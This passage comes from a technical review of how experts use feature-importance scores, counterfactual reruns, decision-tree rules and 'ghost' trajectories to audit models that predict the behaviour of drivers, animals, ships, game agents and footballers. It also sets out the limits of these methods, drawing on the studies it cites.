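The sign affects which way the car turns, but not its reward, since both routes are equally long. The sign still helps an observer estimate the reward, because a distance of 10 miles identifies the junction where the expected reward is 8 rather than the average of 8.5. Direction and distance get equal behaviour scores because either one identifies the junction in this small world. These scores depend on how the method fills in missing inputs. If we instead assume that the car follows only the direction and chooses at random without it, direction scores +0.5 and distance 0.

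Several earlier studies applied SHAP to an agent's estimate of reward. Beechey and colleagues warn against reading such scores as reasons for what the agent did. In their noughts and crosses example, the agent must block its opponent to avoid losing. The opponent's two marks have the highest scores for the outcome, but every square scores zero for the reward estimate, because every game between these players ends in a draw and the estimate never changes. A coach looking at those zeros would conclude that nothing on the board mattered.

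The framework is supported by proofs and small examples. One example, a 4×4 version of Minesweeper with about 175,000 states, was already near the limit of what can be calculated exactly. Beechey and colleagues leave tests with users to future work.

### How an expert reads the scores

For the amber light, a typical view would start at 0.50, draw a long bar to the right for the lead car and two short bars to the left for distance and speed, and end at 0.70. An instructor might summarise this as "the model expected a stop because of the lead car". That is fair shorthand for saying that knowing the lead car was braking raised the model's probability of a stop by 0.347, averaged over all orders and measured from a starting point of 0.50.

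The scores don't show why the driver continued. The driver may have ignored the lead car or never noticed it braking. The scores also cover only the inputs the model received. If the instructor wrote "continue" before the replay because of a van close behind, the view shows that none of the three inputs concerns the van, so the model could not have used it directly.

The view also gives the instructor a reason to rewatch the clip. The lead car may have been braking to turn into a side road, leaving the lane clear. If so, the instructor could suspect that the model treats all braking ahead alike, and look for other clips in which the lead car turned off. The score alone doesn't confirm that suspicion, because it would be just as high if the model handled turning cars correctly in other situations.

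An average can also hide how inputs work together. High speed lowers the probability of a stop by 0.10 when only the short distance is known, but by 0.02 when only the lead car is known. Its average score of −0.053 describes neither case well. Specialists can misread these scores too. Beechey and colleagues report that they misinterpreted scores for a simulated taxi in an earlier paper, partly because they had considered only some of the combinations of inputs.

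### When an input mattered

So far each input has had a single value, but a behaviour model usually receives a history. If it receives the three inputs ten times a second for two seconds, the history has 20 time steps and 60 separate values. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020), a paper about fraud detection, describes three ways to divide a prediction over such a history. Its software can score each feature across the whole history, each time step with all its features, or each pair of a feature and a time step.

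| What gets a score | Number of scores | Combinations for an exact calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Each feature | 3 | 8 |
| Each time step | 20 | about 1 million |
| Each time step, with the 15 oldest grouped | 6 | 64 |
| Each pair of feature and time step | 60 | about 10¹⁸ |

The grouping in the third row follows a method from the same paper. The software splits the history into an older and a newer part and scores them as two players, which takes only four combinations. It moves the split back from the present until the older part's score falls below a chosen threshold, then treats everything before the split as a single player. The expert loses detail about the distant past, which had little effect on the model's prediction, but gets a steadier estimate for recent steps that takes less computation.

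To score pairs of features and time steps, Bento and colleagues first find the most important features and time steps, then individually score only the pairs that combine them. In their example with 60 events and 10 features, this reduces the number of players from 600 to 13.

The method was tested on a model that detected criminals taking over bank accounts. When the model flagged fraud, the latest event contributed only 41% of its score on average, so a view limited to the current input would have missed more than half of the contributions. Fraud analysts recognised a familiar sequence of enrolment, login and transaction in the important events. The client's age also had high importance, and a later check confirmed that the model raised more false alarms for older clients.

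Zhao and colleagues score every feature-hour pair without grouping. One of their models forecasts temperature from 14 weather features over 24 hours, which makes 336 pairs and 2³³⁶ possible combinations. They start with every value replaced by its average, restore the values one at a time in random order, and record how the error changes. Then they repeat this in reverse order. Each order takes 337 runs of the model, so their usual setting of 32 random orders and their reverses takes about 21,600 runs for one forecast.

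A feature's pair scores don't generally add up to the score it would get as a single player. Suppose a model raises its prediction by 0.30 only when it has two readings of the lead car and one of the speed. If the three readings are scored separately, each gets 0.10, so the lead car's total is 0.20. If the lead car and the speed are scored as two features, each gets 0.15. Auditors comparing two displays should therefore check that both divide the history in the same way.

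Computing time depends on the grouping and the size of the sample. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) compared several methods on a standard forecasting dataset, with a sampling budget of 50 for each. KernelSHAP, a general method not designed for sequences, took 0.03 seconds per forecast, TimeSHAP took 2.0, and scoring groups of related features over stretches of time took 0.47. Even at 2 seconds each, 300 amber-light disagreements would take only ten minutes, though 50 is a very small sample for 60 players.

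Grouping inputs in terms the expert uses can leave few enough groups to calculate importance exactly, without sampling. *ShaTS* (2025), a method for finding faults in industrial equipment, grouped its inputs by time step (10 groups), by sensor or actuator (44), or by process (6). It sampled 20 combinations per group, or 880 for the sensors and actuators, where an exact calculation would need about 18 trillion. For the processes it sampled 120, although an exact calculation would have needed only 63.

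### One moment, a group of moments, or all of them

The scores for the amber light are local, meaning they explain a single prediction. Global importance summarises an input's role over all predictions. The average of an input's local scores can be useless as a global measure because positive and negative scores can cancel. Suppose the lead car brakes in half of all approaches. Braking adds 0.30 to the probability of a stop each time, and not braking subtracts 0.30. The average is zero, although the input matters every time. Beechey and colleagues proved that the average is zero for every input when the software fills in missing values from matching cases and the average covers all the situations the agent meets.

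Analysts commonly average the absolute values of feature-importance scores. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) does this for agents playing the video game Ms. Pac-Man. One of its three agents always took the same action, and all that agent's features scored close to zero. The scores were low because there was no variation in its actions to explain, so they are not evidence that the features are irrelevant to the game.

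Subgroup importance lies between the two and often suits an audit best. An instructor could average the lead car's score over the 300 amber-light disagreements and compare it with the average over the 700 approaches in which the driver stopped. The instructor can keep the scores' signs, because positive and negative scores need not cancel within a subgroup. If the model's probability is 0.70 in both groups but the lead car's average score is clearly higher among the disagreements, the model may be giving that input too much weight. If the averages are similar, the comparison gives no reason to suspect that input.

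### Expert and novice herders

*Predicting and Understanding Human Action Decisions during Skillful Joint-Action via Machine Learning* (Auletta, Kallen and colleagues, 2022) used global importance to compare skilled and unskilled people. In the study's game, two players at a large touch screen each steer a herder to drive four wandering virtual cows into a pen. The model predicted which cow, if any, a player would be herding next.

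The novice data came from 40 successful games by 10 pairs, and the expert data came from 48 games by three pairs who had each already played more than 100 successful games. A research assistant who didn't know the purpose of the study watched replays, slowing them down where necessary, and labelled which cow each player was herding at each moment. The team then trained separate neural networks on experts and novices. Each network received one second of play, as 48 features at 25 time steps, and predicted the player's choice 640 or 1,280 milliseconds later.

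All the networks were correct about 95% of the time on players of the same skill level, but they did much worse on the other group.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy at 640 ms | Accuracy at 1,280 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | Novices | 95.3% | 95.8% |
| Experts | Experts | 95.2% | 94.7% |
| Experts | Novices | 40.7% | 37.7% |
| Novices | Experts | 57.7% | 58.1% |

Auletta and colleagues describe the mismatched results as near or below chance, although guessing evenly among the five options would be right only 20% of the time. The drop is still large enough to show that the networks learned something specific to each group.

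The researchers calculated SHAP values for 6,000 test cases per model and ranked the features by their average. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Between experts and novices, tau averaged −0.05 at the shorter interval and 0.12 at the longer one. The supplementary results weaken this evidence that the two groups rely on different information. Across all 48 features, rankings for the same group at the two intervals agreed hardly any better, averaging about 0.12 for experts and 0.02 for novices, so much of the mismatch between the groups may have nothing to do with skill.

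The finding about individual features is more convincing. For every cow and both intervals, the most important feature in the expert models was the distance between that cow and the player's partner. In the novice models, the partner's distance and the player's own distance scored about the same. For the first cow at 640 milliseconds, the partner's distance scored 0.037 and the player's own 0.021 in the expert model, against 0.025 and 0.023 in the novice model. Auletta and colleagues conclude that experts attend more to which cows their partner is better placed to herd.

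This conclusion assumes, as they acknowledge, that the model's inputs include the information people use and that the model weighs it as people do. Their results include a possible exception. A player's speed and acceleration ranked high when the novice model predicted that the player would herd no cow. Novices moved between cows more slowly, and the model may simply have detected a movement already under way. The rankings also average over all the test cases, about 95% of which the models predicted correctly. An analyst would have to score the disagreements separately to learn about them.

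### Comparing definitions of an attack

Behavioural neuroscientists use the same scores to compare classifiers of animal behaviour. Goodwin, Choong and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Simple Behavioral Analysis (SimBA) as a platform for explainable machine learning*. If a behaviour occurs in 10% of video frames on average and the classifier gives a new frame a 75% probability, the scores divide the 65-percentage-point difference among the features. These scores show how SimBA recognises an attack in a frame rather than how it might predict one.

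SimBA calculates hundreds of features per frame, and few of them mean much to a biologist on their own. Goodwin and colleagues therefore add up the features' scores within each of seven categories, such as the distance between the animals or the movement of the intruder. They subdivide each category into six time windows, from a single frame to half a second. Grouping the features also lets them compare classifiers that track different numbers of body parts and so have different features.

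Goodwin and colleagues at the University of Washington compared classifiers of mouse attacks from four laboratories. All were accurate on their own recordings, and in all of them distance and movement mattered more than body shape. But the shape of the resident mouse, whose cage the intruder enters, played a very different role in Stanford's classifier. To check whether Stanford defined an attack differently, the team labelled Stanford's videos by its own definition. The two sets of labels agreed almost perfectly (R² = 0.998). They think the classifiers probably differed because Stanford used a different strain of resident mouse. The importance scores showed that the classifiers used features differently even though the annotators agreed, but the scores alone couldn't establish that the mice were the cause.

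A high score doesn't show the direction of a relationship either, so the team plotted the scores against the feature values. They found that the classifiers' predicted probability of an attack rose as the animals got closer together. They warn users not to treat such relationships as causal.

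## When do feature-importance scores mislead the expert?

An expert can easily draw a wrong conclusion from a faithful score, meaning one that describes the model correctly, by assuming that the model's reasons resemble the agent's. The score is evidence only about the model. For example, the lead car's high score at the amber light doesn't show that the driver noticed the car.

### An accurate model with unexpected reasons

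Good predictions don't show that a model's reasons resemble the agent's either. In *Towards Explainable Deep Learning for Ship Trajectory Prediction in Inland Waterways*, Legel, Söffker and colleagues (2026) trained models on more than three years of traffic on a 16-kilometre stretch of the Rhine. The models predicted each ship's path over the next five minutes from the previous five. Some versions could also take nearby ships into account, as a skipper would.

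These versions learned a distance for each of 48 types of encounter, such as an oncoming ship that is getting closer and is 10–20 metres to the side. Another ship's weight is the learned distance minus the ship's actual distance along the river, or zero if the ship is further away than the learned distance, so a reader can see which ships the model leaves out.

The best version of this mechanism reduced the mean error after five minutes from 45.1 metres to 38.4 metres. But its learned distances, which all started at 100 metres, didn't increase for any type of oncoming ship and shrank for those getting closer, so it gave no weight to any oncoming ship more than 100 metres away. Legel and colleagues think this happened because the weighting didn't distinguish the ship being predicted from its neighbours.

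A version that did make this distinction had a mean error of 40.9 metres. As expected, it took account of most approaching ships from further away, but it tended to give more weight to ships far to the side than to those passing close by. The researchers suggest that these closer ships may already have settled on a course, but they haven't tested this. They conclude that the gain in accuracy doesn't come entirely from a causal link between the ships' movements.

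### One prediction, several sets of scores

A prediction can have more than one correct set of scores, because the scores depend on choices about the inputs and the background data. The table shows this for the amber-light prediction of 0.70, with distance, speed and the lead car's braking assumed to be unrelated in the recordings so that both ways of filling in missing inputs initially give the same scores. In the second and third rows, the software fills in the missing inputs from matching cases.

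| Set-up | Starting point | Lead car | Distance | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three inputs, all recorded approaches | 0.50 | +0.347 | −0.093 | −0.053 |
| Lead car's braking given as two matching inputs | 0.50 | +0.165 each | −0.083 | −0.047 |
| Lead car's braking given at 20 matching time steps | 0.50 | +0.015 each | −0.067 | −0.036 |
| Three inputs, only approaches with the lead car braking | 0.80 | 0 | −0.065 | −0.035 |

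The second row shows how correlated features share credit. Suppose the model takes "brake lights on" and "speed falling" as inputs for the lead car, and the two always agree in the recordings. Each receives a score of +0.165, even if the model uses only the brake lights, because either input reveals the other. If the software instead fills in missing inputs from any recorded case, the brake lights get +0.347 and the falling speed gets zero. A retrained model might use the falling speed instead, which would swap these two scores without changing any prediction on the recordings.

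*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when features are strongly related, a ranking of all the features can't both reflect each individual model and stay the same after retraining. This is because equally good models rank the related features in opposite orders. In a credit model, for example, either income or the ratio of debt to income could come out as the main factor, depending on the random seed used in training. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

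They propose averaging the scores of at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where the features are interchangeable. This suits an analyst who wants to know which features matter in the data. But an auditor usually judges one particular model, which the average may not describe. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scoring features separately can fail even for simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead.

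The last row of the table uses different background data, the recorded cases that supply the missing values. If an analyst uses only rush-hour approaches in which the lead car always brakes, the starting point rises to 0.80 and the lead car scores zero. The scores now explain why this prediction is lower than usual for approaches with a braking lead car, and the braking can't explain that difference because all those approaches share it. An instructor who doesn't know which cases were used might wrongly conclude that the model ignores the lead car, so a feature-importance view should state its background cases.

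Filling in missing inputs can also create situations that never occur. *FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) gives the example of a bicycle-hire model that receives both the month and the season. Changing only the month can produce July in winter. No such case appears in the model's training data, so its prediction there may be meaningless, but it still affects the scores. FINCH avoids this by using only real cases similar to the one being explained. However, using matching cases can give a positive score to an input the model never uses, as in the brake-light example.

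Additive scores can hide interactions too. Kleinau and colleagues cite the function x + y + xy. If x and y are both 1 and the background value of each is 0, the output is 3 and each input scores 1.5. The function 1.5x + 1.5y gives the same scores, so an expert who sees only the scores can't tell the two functions apart. But setting x to 0 lowers the first output by 2 and the second by only 1.5, because the first function also loses the interaction term xy.

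Successive time steps are especially strongly correlated because the lead car's braking usually changes little in a tenth of a second. In the third row of the table, 20 matching time steps score +0.015 each. They total about +0.30, but a chart with a separate bar for each step makes the lead car look less important than distance or speed. Filling in missing steps from any recorded case doesn't help, because it can make the lead car appear to brake and release several times a second. Adding up the steps' scores or scoring the steps as a group makes the lead car's contribution visible again.

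### When methods contradict each other

An expert can compare several attribution methods to find out which scores depend on the choice of method. Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and Andrienko (2026), in *Going Beyond Model-Centric XAI towards Human-Centric Explanations*, built a display for this and tried it on fishing vessels. Their model classifies a recorded stretch of movement as moving forward, trawling, entering or leaving port, or anchoring, rather than predicting the vessel's next action. The model is a random forest of 100 decision trees that uses nine features of the vessel's speed, track shape and distance from port. Its accuracy was 97%.

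The display shows three attribution methods side by side. TreeSHAP calculates Shapley values from the structure of the trees. KernelSHAP estimates them by running the model on sampled combinations of inputs. LIME fits a simple linear model to the predictions for slightly altered copies of a case. For each method, a grid shows whether low, medium or high values of a feature count for or against a class. Squares on the grid show how many of the 9,515 if-then rules extracted from the forest use those values to predict the class.

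High speed was a sign of forward movement under every method, but the results for curvature, which is low for a nearly straight track and higher for one with many turns, conflicted. TreeSHAP gave low curvature a negative score for forward movement, while KernelSHAP, LIME and the rules treated it as a positive sign. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues favour the positive interpretation, because a vessel moving straight ahead should have low curvature. They suggest that TreeSHAP may have captured a complex interaction between features.

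But what vessels normally do doesn't show what the model learned. If the model had learned something implausible, a faithful method would give scores that look wrong to an expert. The paper also suggests that contradictions arise because LIME's linear model is too simple, but this doesn't explain why KernelSHAP agreed with LIME here. KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP both calculate Shapley values, so the contradiction could come from a difference in how they fill in missing inputs. Curvature also matters, since *A Hybrid Human-Centric approach to combining Rule-based and Attribute based Explanations* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and Andrienko, 2025), which describes an earlier stage of the work, found it to be the most influential feature for forward movement.

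The 2026 paper advises experts to inspect the tracks behind a suspicious result, correct any wrong labels and propose constraints on the rules. If one method keeps contradicting both domain knowledge and the other methods, the expert can give it less weight or leave it out. This is risky in an audit because the method may be revealing a real fault in the model. Running the model first on tracks that differ mainly in curvature would be safer.

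In *XALIGN*, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) extended the display and applied it to credit and weather data. They warn that agreement between methods doesn't mean the model is correct, fair or causally valid. The methods can also agree with each other but contradict the rules, as they did for credit applicants with other instalment plans. The researchers treat such contradictions as places to investigate.

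They also warn against reading the number of rules as a measure of importance. A tree can use a feature in many branches that few cases reach, which adds rules but hardly affects the predictions. All three specialists who tried the display said they could identify the features behind a prediction, but only one agreed that they understood why the model had made it. The specialist in weather data, who knew less about explanation methods, found it harder to connect the rules to the scores.

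### What a score implies about similar cases

An instructor can't reliably tell from a Shapley value whether the model would have given "stop" a higher probability if the car had been slightly slower. Suppose a model uses speed alone, and the average probability it gives "stop" is 0.50. If it gives "stop" a probability of 0.70 at 50 km/h, the Shapley value for speed is +0.20. That value is the same whether the probability rises or falls at 49 km/h.

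Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general version of this result. It covers attribution methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** The scores add up to the full difference from the starting point, as they do for the amber light.
- **Linearity:** If the model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

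SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Integrated gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a path from a reference case to the real one.

The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the case in question and that the background data include values outside the range being examined. The set of possible models must be flexible enough to combine any local behaviour of interest with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this condition. Linear models don't, and their scores do reveal how they respond to a change.

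Under these assumptions, a model can have any given score together with any given behaviour near the case. A test based only on the scores therefore can't be guaranteed to beat random guessing, for example at deciding whether the prediction rises or falls with speed. This is a worst-case result, so it may not hold for the networks that developers actually train.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the scores could be used to judge if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They used five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and trained ten networks on each. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods that examine only small changes sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The results for integrated gradients also depended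 on the choice of reference case, and there was no general way to know the right one in advance.

The amber-light scores may still be correct, but it is a mistake to use them to predict what the model would do with a different input.

### Looking for an unknown fault

Experts may also hope that the scores will reveal a fault they hadn't thought of. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this by building faults into image classifiers. For example, they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of every child in one age group, so that a model could recognise the group by the tag. They compared the faulty models with others that didn't rely on such signals.

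When the researchers supplied tagged images, four attribution methods could highlight the tag, but they had trouble with a blurred background. When the images contained no tag, the scores did not clearly show that the model relied on one.

The methods also often highlighted a visible tag when the model did not rely on it. The researchers measured these false alarms by comparing the maps for tagged images with a map that highlighted only the tag. The similarity ranged from 0.41 to 0.81, on a scale where unrelated images score close to zero and identical images score 1.

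The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Without explanations, the median rating for the faulty model was 4 out of 5. With attribution maps it was 3, whether or not the researchers had warned people about possible false signals. The maps seem to have made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. The median was 2 only in the group that received both the warning and a different kind of explanation, which tests how much a model relies on a concept named in advance.

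Adebayo and colleagues recommend choosing cases that contain the suspected signal and explaining the output linked to it. If an instructor suspects that a model recognises one junction instead of responding to the traffic, the audit needs clips from that junction. However, their experiments used only images, and they say it is unclear whether the results apply to time series. In response, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation and argues, more hopefully, that some may detect unknown signals.

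### Stories about game-playing agents

People can also go wrong when they turn a pattern of scores into a story about an agent. Saliency maps, which show the importance of each part of an image, are common in research on agents that play video games. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) found 46 claims based on such maps in 11 papers. Forty proposed an explanation of what the agent was doing, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

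Atrey and colleagues tested some typical claims by changing the state of the game. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks, and can score well by opening a tunnel through the wall. A trained agent's map highlighted the tunnel, which seemed to show that the agent had learned to aim there. If so, the highlight should have followed the tunnel when the researchers moved it sideways, but it weakened when they moved the bricks left and strengthened when they moved them right. Moving the ball and paddle as well didn't restore the original pattern.

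Two more tests used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The maps often highlighted the displayed score, so the researchers changed the number on the screen in four ways. The agent played worse to varying degrees, but the maps barely changed. The agent was responding to the number, but the strength of the highlighting did not show how. The maps also seemed to highlight enemies more when they were close to the player, but the researchers found no consistent relationship over 1,000 frames, and moving the enemies had almost no effect on their importance.

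The experiments show that plausible explanations based on saliency maps can fail a direct test. They covered two games and one type of agent, so they don't show how often such explanations are wrong. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but can't explain it on their own.

More recent work has tried to make the maps more rigorous. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that researchers typically inspect a few maps from one agent by eye, and proposes a more systematic, quantitative analysis. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) presents an Atari system whose workings are fully known, so researchers can check explanations against it. It points out that earlier work did not provide such a check because it compared the maps with human eye movements, not with the agent's own computation.

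### Using scores as hypotheses

Despite these objections, the scores are still useful as a source of hypotheses to test. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating each hypothesis in a standard form: a feature is important, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which leads to a certain behaviour. For the amber light, an instructor could write a falsifiable hypothesis that the lead car's brake lights have a high score, so the model has learned to treat them as a sign of stopping and will predict "stop" whenever they are on.

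To test whether the model relies on brake lights, an analyst can change them in the input and run the model again. But if brake lights and falling speed always occur together in the recordings, changing only one produces a combination the model was never trained on. New recordings in which the lead car slows without braking provide a better test.

Bilodeau and colleagues also favour running the model repeatedly. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether changing ten features by 5% can change the output by more than 1%. The check never raises a false alarm and finds more than 90% of real effects, if the output can't change faster than the inputs. Checking all 300 amber-light disagreements would take 6 million runs, which may be practical for a small model but would take a lot of compute for a large one. An instructor with a narrower question, such as whether a slightly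 slower car would change the prediction, needs far fewer runs.

Another option is a model that people can inspect directly. If the amber-light model has only three yes-or-no inputs, an instructor can read all eight of its possible predictions without any scores. The river-traffic model can only partly be inspected this way. Its learned distances showed that it was leaving out oncoming ships, but a positive weight doesn't show how much a ship changed the predicted path. Legel and colleagues plan to investigate this by changing the inputs.

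## How is the predicted action compared with the action taken?

Experts can make a counterfactual comparison between the real case and an altered version of it, for example by rerunning the model on a changed input. They also ask why the model predicted one action rather than another, draw the predicted path beside the real one, or compare groups of similar sequences.

| Comparison | What it can answer | Question at the amber light |
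|---|---|---|
| Change an input and rerun the model | What the prediction depends on | Would the model still predict "stop" if the lead car weren't braking? |
| Ask why one action and not another | What separates cases with different predictions | What is the most similar case in which the model predicts "continue"? |
| Draw both paths | Where and when the prediction and the record part | Where would the predicted car start to brake? |
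| Compare groups of sequences | Whether a pattern holds in many cases and in the recordings | How often do drivers stop with and without a braking car ahead? |

### Changing one input

Suppose the instructor changes the lead car's input to "not braking" and leaves the short distance and high speed unchanged. The probability of "stop" falls from 0.70 to 0.20, so the predicted action changes to "continue".

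This drop of 0.50 is larger than both the lead car's Shapley value of 0.347 and the drop of 0.40 when the software removed the input. Removing the input hides whether the lead car is braking, so the software averages over both possibilities. If lead cars brake in 20% of the background cases, the average is 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.30, the figure in the earlier table. All three numbers are correct, but only the 0.50 measures the effect of changing the input from one value to the other.

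The earlier table also shows that no other single change would flip the prediction. Given only the distance and the lead car, the model assigns "stop" a probability of 0.75, which is an average over high and lower speeds. The probability at high speed is 0.70, so at a lower speed it must be above 0.75. By the same reasoning, it must be above 0.78 at a longer distance.

The prediction flipped when the instructor reran the model on the altered scene, which shows that the prediction depends on the lead car. The rerun doesn't show what the driver would have done in that scene, because it involved only the model. The new prediction matches the driver's real action, so the instructor might conclude, without evidence, that the driver hadn't noticed the brake lights.

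In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) report two experiments with 364 people in total. Counterfactual explanations of an AI system's predictions made participants more likely to believe that the factors it used were causes in the real world. Telling them that such systems capture correlations, and not necessarily causes, weakened the effect. The participants were lay people, so a driving instructor might be harder to mislead, but a display could easily carry the same warning.

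Some tools let the expert make the change directly on the replay. *Interactive exploratory soccer data analytics* (Delibas, Uzun and colleagues, 2019) describes a football tool in which the user can pause the match, drag a player to a new position or draw a different pass, and the software then recalculates its scores. In one demonstration, moving the receiver slightly reduced a pass's risk score from 11.3 to 0. The tool can also draw the area in which an opponent might intercept the pass, and the drawing showed that two opponents were now outside it. The score fell to exactly 0 because that area has a sharp edge, so the drop reflects the formula more than the safety of the pass.

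The same tool has a separate model of pass success that uses only the points where a pass starts and ends. If a coach dragged a defender into the path of the ball, the prediction wouldn't change, so an edit that has no effect can reveal a missing input.

### Asking why the model didn't choose the other action

When an expert asks "why not?" about an action the model didn't predict, the software looks for a case where the model does predict it, so the expert doesn't have to guess which input to change. In *Why? Why not? When?*, Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2022) built PolicyExplainer, which answers such questions about agents trained by reinforcement learning. It explains an agent's own policy, but an analyst could apply the same method to a behaviour model's predicted actions.

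PolicyExplainer first trains a decision tree, a branching series of tests on the inputs, to reproduce the action the agent chooses in each state. Every route through the tree ends in an action and can be written as a rule of the form "if these conditions hold, take this action". The tool uses these rules to answer three questions:

- **Why this action?** It finds the route that the current state follows through the tree and displays its rule.
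- **Why not another action?** It finds the most similar state in which the agent takes the other action, and displays the rules for both states.
- **When does the agent take this action?** It finds all the routes that end in the action and displays the rules for the three that cover the most states.

One demonstration uses a simulated robot that collects two boxes and takes them to a goal. It can hold both at once, but its developers trained it to carry only one. An imaginary user sees it pass the second box and asks why it moved east instead of picking the box up. According to the two rules in the answer, the robot moves east when it has room for one more box and picks up a box when it has room for two. The user then asks when the robot picks up boxes, and learns that it does so only when it is carrying none. This "when" answer showed that the explanation suggested by the "why not" answer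 also applied in other positions.

In the amber-light example, the most similar case with the prediction "continue" would probably have the same speed and distance, but the lead car would not be braking. But PolicyExplainer measures similarity as the straight-line distance between two lists of feature values, so which case is most similar can depend on the units. If speed is in kilometres per hour and braking is recorded as 0 or 1, a change in the lead car's braking counts the same as a 1 km/h change in speed. An analyst would need to put the features on comparable scales before looking for the most similar case.

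The tree also leaves out how strongly the model preferred an action, so it would treat a 0.70 prediction of "stop" the same as a 0.99 prediction. The trees matched their agents' choices in at least 99% of states, but a tree can reach the same choices in a different way, so its rules don't necessarily show how the agent chose.

Mishra and colleagues compared PolicyExplainer's visual explanations with written ones in a study of ten computer science students who had little or no experience of reinforcement learning. The students used a simulated taxi that picks up and delivers a passenger. They rated the visual explanations as easier to understand, less demanding and better for trust. On average, they took 40 seconds to understand a visual answer to "why?" and 98 seconds to understand a written one. The average for written answers excludes trials in which students gave up, so the real gap was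 probably larger. Finally, the students explored the tool freely, imagining they were supervisors who had to report anything unexpected. The researchers didn't measure how well they did this, so the study mainly shows that people could follow the explanations.

Three HIV researchers also tried the tool on a simulated agent that chooses among four drug treatments based on six measures, such as the amount of free virus. One said the questions "actually makes us think and check about the other possibilities". A member of the research team operated the tool for them, so the sessions don't show how well they would have managed alone.

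### Drawing the predicted path beside the real one

Sports analysts often draw a model's prediction as a "ghost", a simulated player who moves across the replay next to the real one. An early version used by the Toronto Raptors basketball team, described in 2013, needed a lot of manual annotation. Le, Carr and colleagues (2017), in *Data-Driven Ghosting using Deep Imitation Learning*, instead trained football ghosts on recordings of 100 matches. The recordings contained about 17,400 sequences of one team defending, with positions recorded ten times a second.

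The ghosts start from the real defenders' positions in the first frame and then follow the model's predictions. To stop errors from building up, the researchers trained the model on its own predictions, first for one step and eventually for 50 steps, or five seconds. They trained the ten outfield roles separately and then together. The finished ghosts were about 4 metres from the real players on average, whereas simpler training methods often produced errors of 20–30 metres.

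The model also takes the defending team's identity as input, so an analyst can ask how another team might have defended the same attack. Le and colleagues demonstrate this with a goal that Fulham scored against Swansea. A separate model used the players' positions to estimate the probability of a goal.

| Defenders | Estimated probability of a goal |
|---|---|
| Swansea's real players | 69.1% |
| Ghosts of an average team in the league | 71.8% |
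| Ghosts of Manchester City | 41.7% |

The replay shows where the difference came from. Fulham scored from a rebound that reached an unmarked attacker. Swansea's number 2 and the league-average ghost in the same role both failed to cover him, but the Manchester City ghost had run back earlier and was close enough to challenge the shot. A coach can check this explanation by watching the replay, which would be much harder with the probabilities alone. *Simulating Defensive Trajectories in American Football for Predicting League Average Defensive Movements* (Schmid, Blauberger and Lames, 2021) applied the same approach to American football.

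In *Team-Scouter*, Cao, Xie and colleagues use a similar comparison to help football clubs choose new players. Their model receives the last ten actions in the match and the identities of the team and the player with the ball. It predicts the type of the next action, such as a pass or a shot, and where on the pitch it will end. To simulate a transfer, the software replaces the current player's identity with the candidate's and runs the model on situations from the club's real matches.

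The results appear on a map of the pitch divided into 96 rectangles. Each rectangle shows how often the candidate's simulated actions end there, how much they differ from the original actions, and how much more or less valuable they are. An action's value is the rise in the team's probability of scoring soon plus the fall in the opponent's, as estimated by two other models.

Two experts who hadn't helped to design the system tried it. A data analyst looked for a replacement for Cristiano Ronaldo at Real Madrid. Of the four candidates, Luis Suárez's simulated actions differed most from Ronaldo's in the team's most successful attacking pattern, and were also the most valuable. A coach looked for a winger for Manchester City and preferred Riyad Mahrez to two others, although the model valued all three candidates' actions below those of the current player, Leroy Sané. The coach noted that Manchester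 City had signed Mahrez after that season. This is weak support for the model, because it is only one case and the coach already knew about the transfer.

A difference on this map isn't necessarily a disagreement in the audit sense, because the simulated and real actions belong to different players. Some of the difference may also be ordinary prediction error, which an auditor could measure by first running the model with the original player's identity. If the simulated Ronaldo differs from the real Ronaldo as much as the simulated Suárez does, an auditor can learn little about the transfer from the map.

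Drawing a single predicted path can also mislead. Suppose a model predicts that, three seconds after the light changes, a car will either be stopped at the line, with probability 0.70, or be 20 metres past it, with probability 0.30. The average predicted position is 6 metres past the line, inside the junction, where the car would not be in either case. A display should draw the stopping and continuing paths separately and label each with its probability. *Monte Carlo Pass Search* (2026) generates many possible futures for each alternative football pass, so that an analyst can see the risk of a bad result as well as the average.

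### What a player would do and what a player should do

A ghost is a prediction that is easy to mistake for advice. Le and colleagues introduce their ghosts as what a typical team "might have done", but in a caption they describe them as where Swansea's defenders "should have been". The second description isn't justified for the league-average ghosts, which the researchers estimated were slightly more likely than the real defenders to concede the goal.

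They also compared whole teams, counting a player as out of position when his distance from his ghost was among the largest 20% in the league. The two teams that stood out most were the one that conceded the fewest goals and the one that conceded the most. A large distance from the ghost shows that a team defends unusually, which may be a weakness or the reason for its success.

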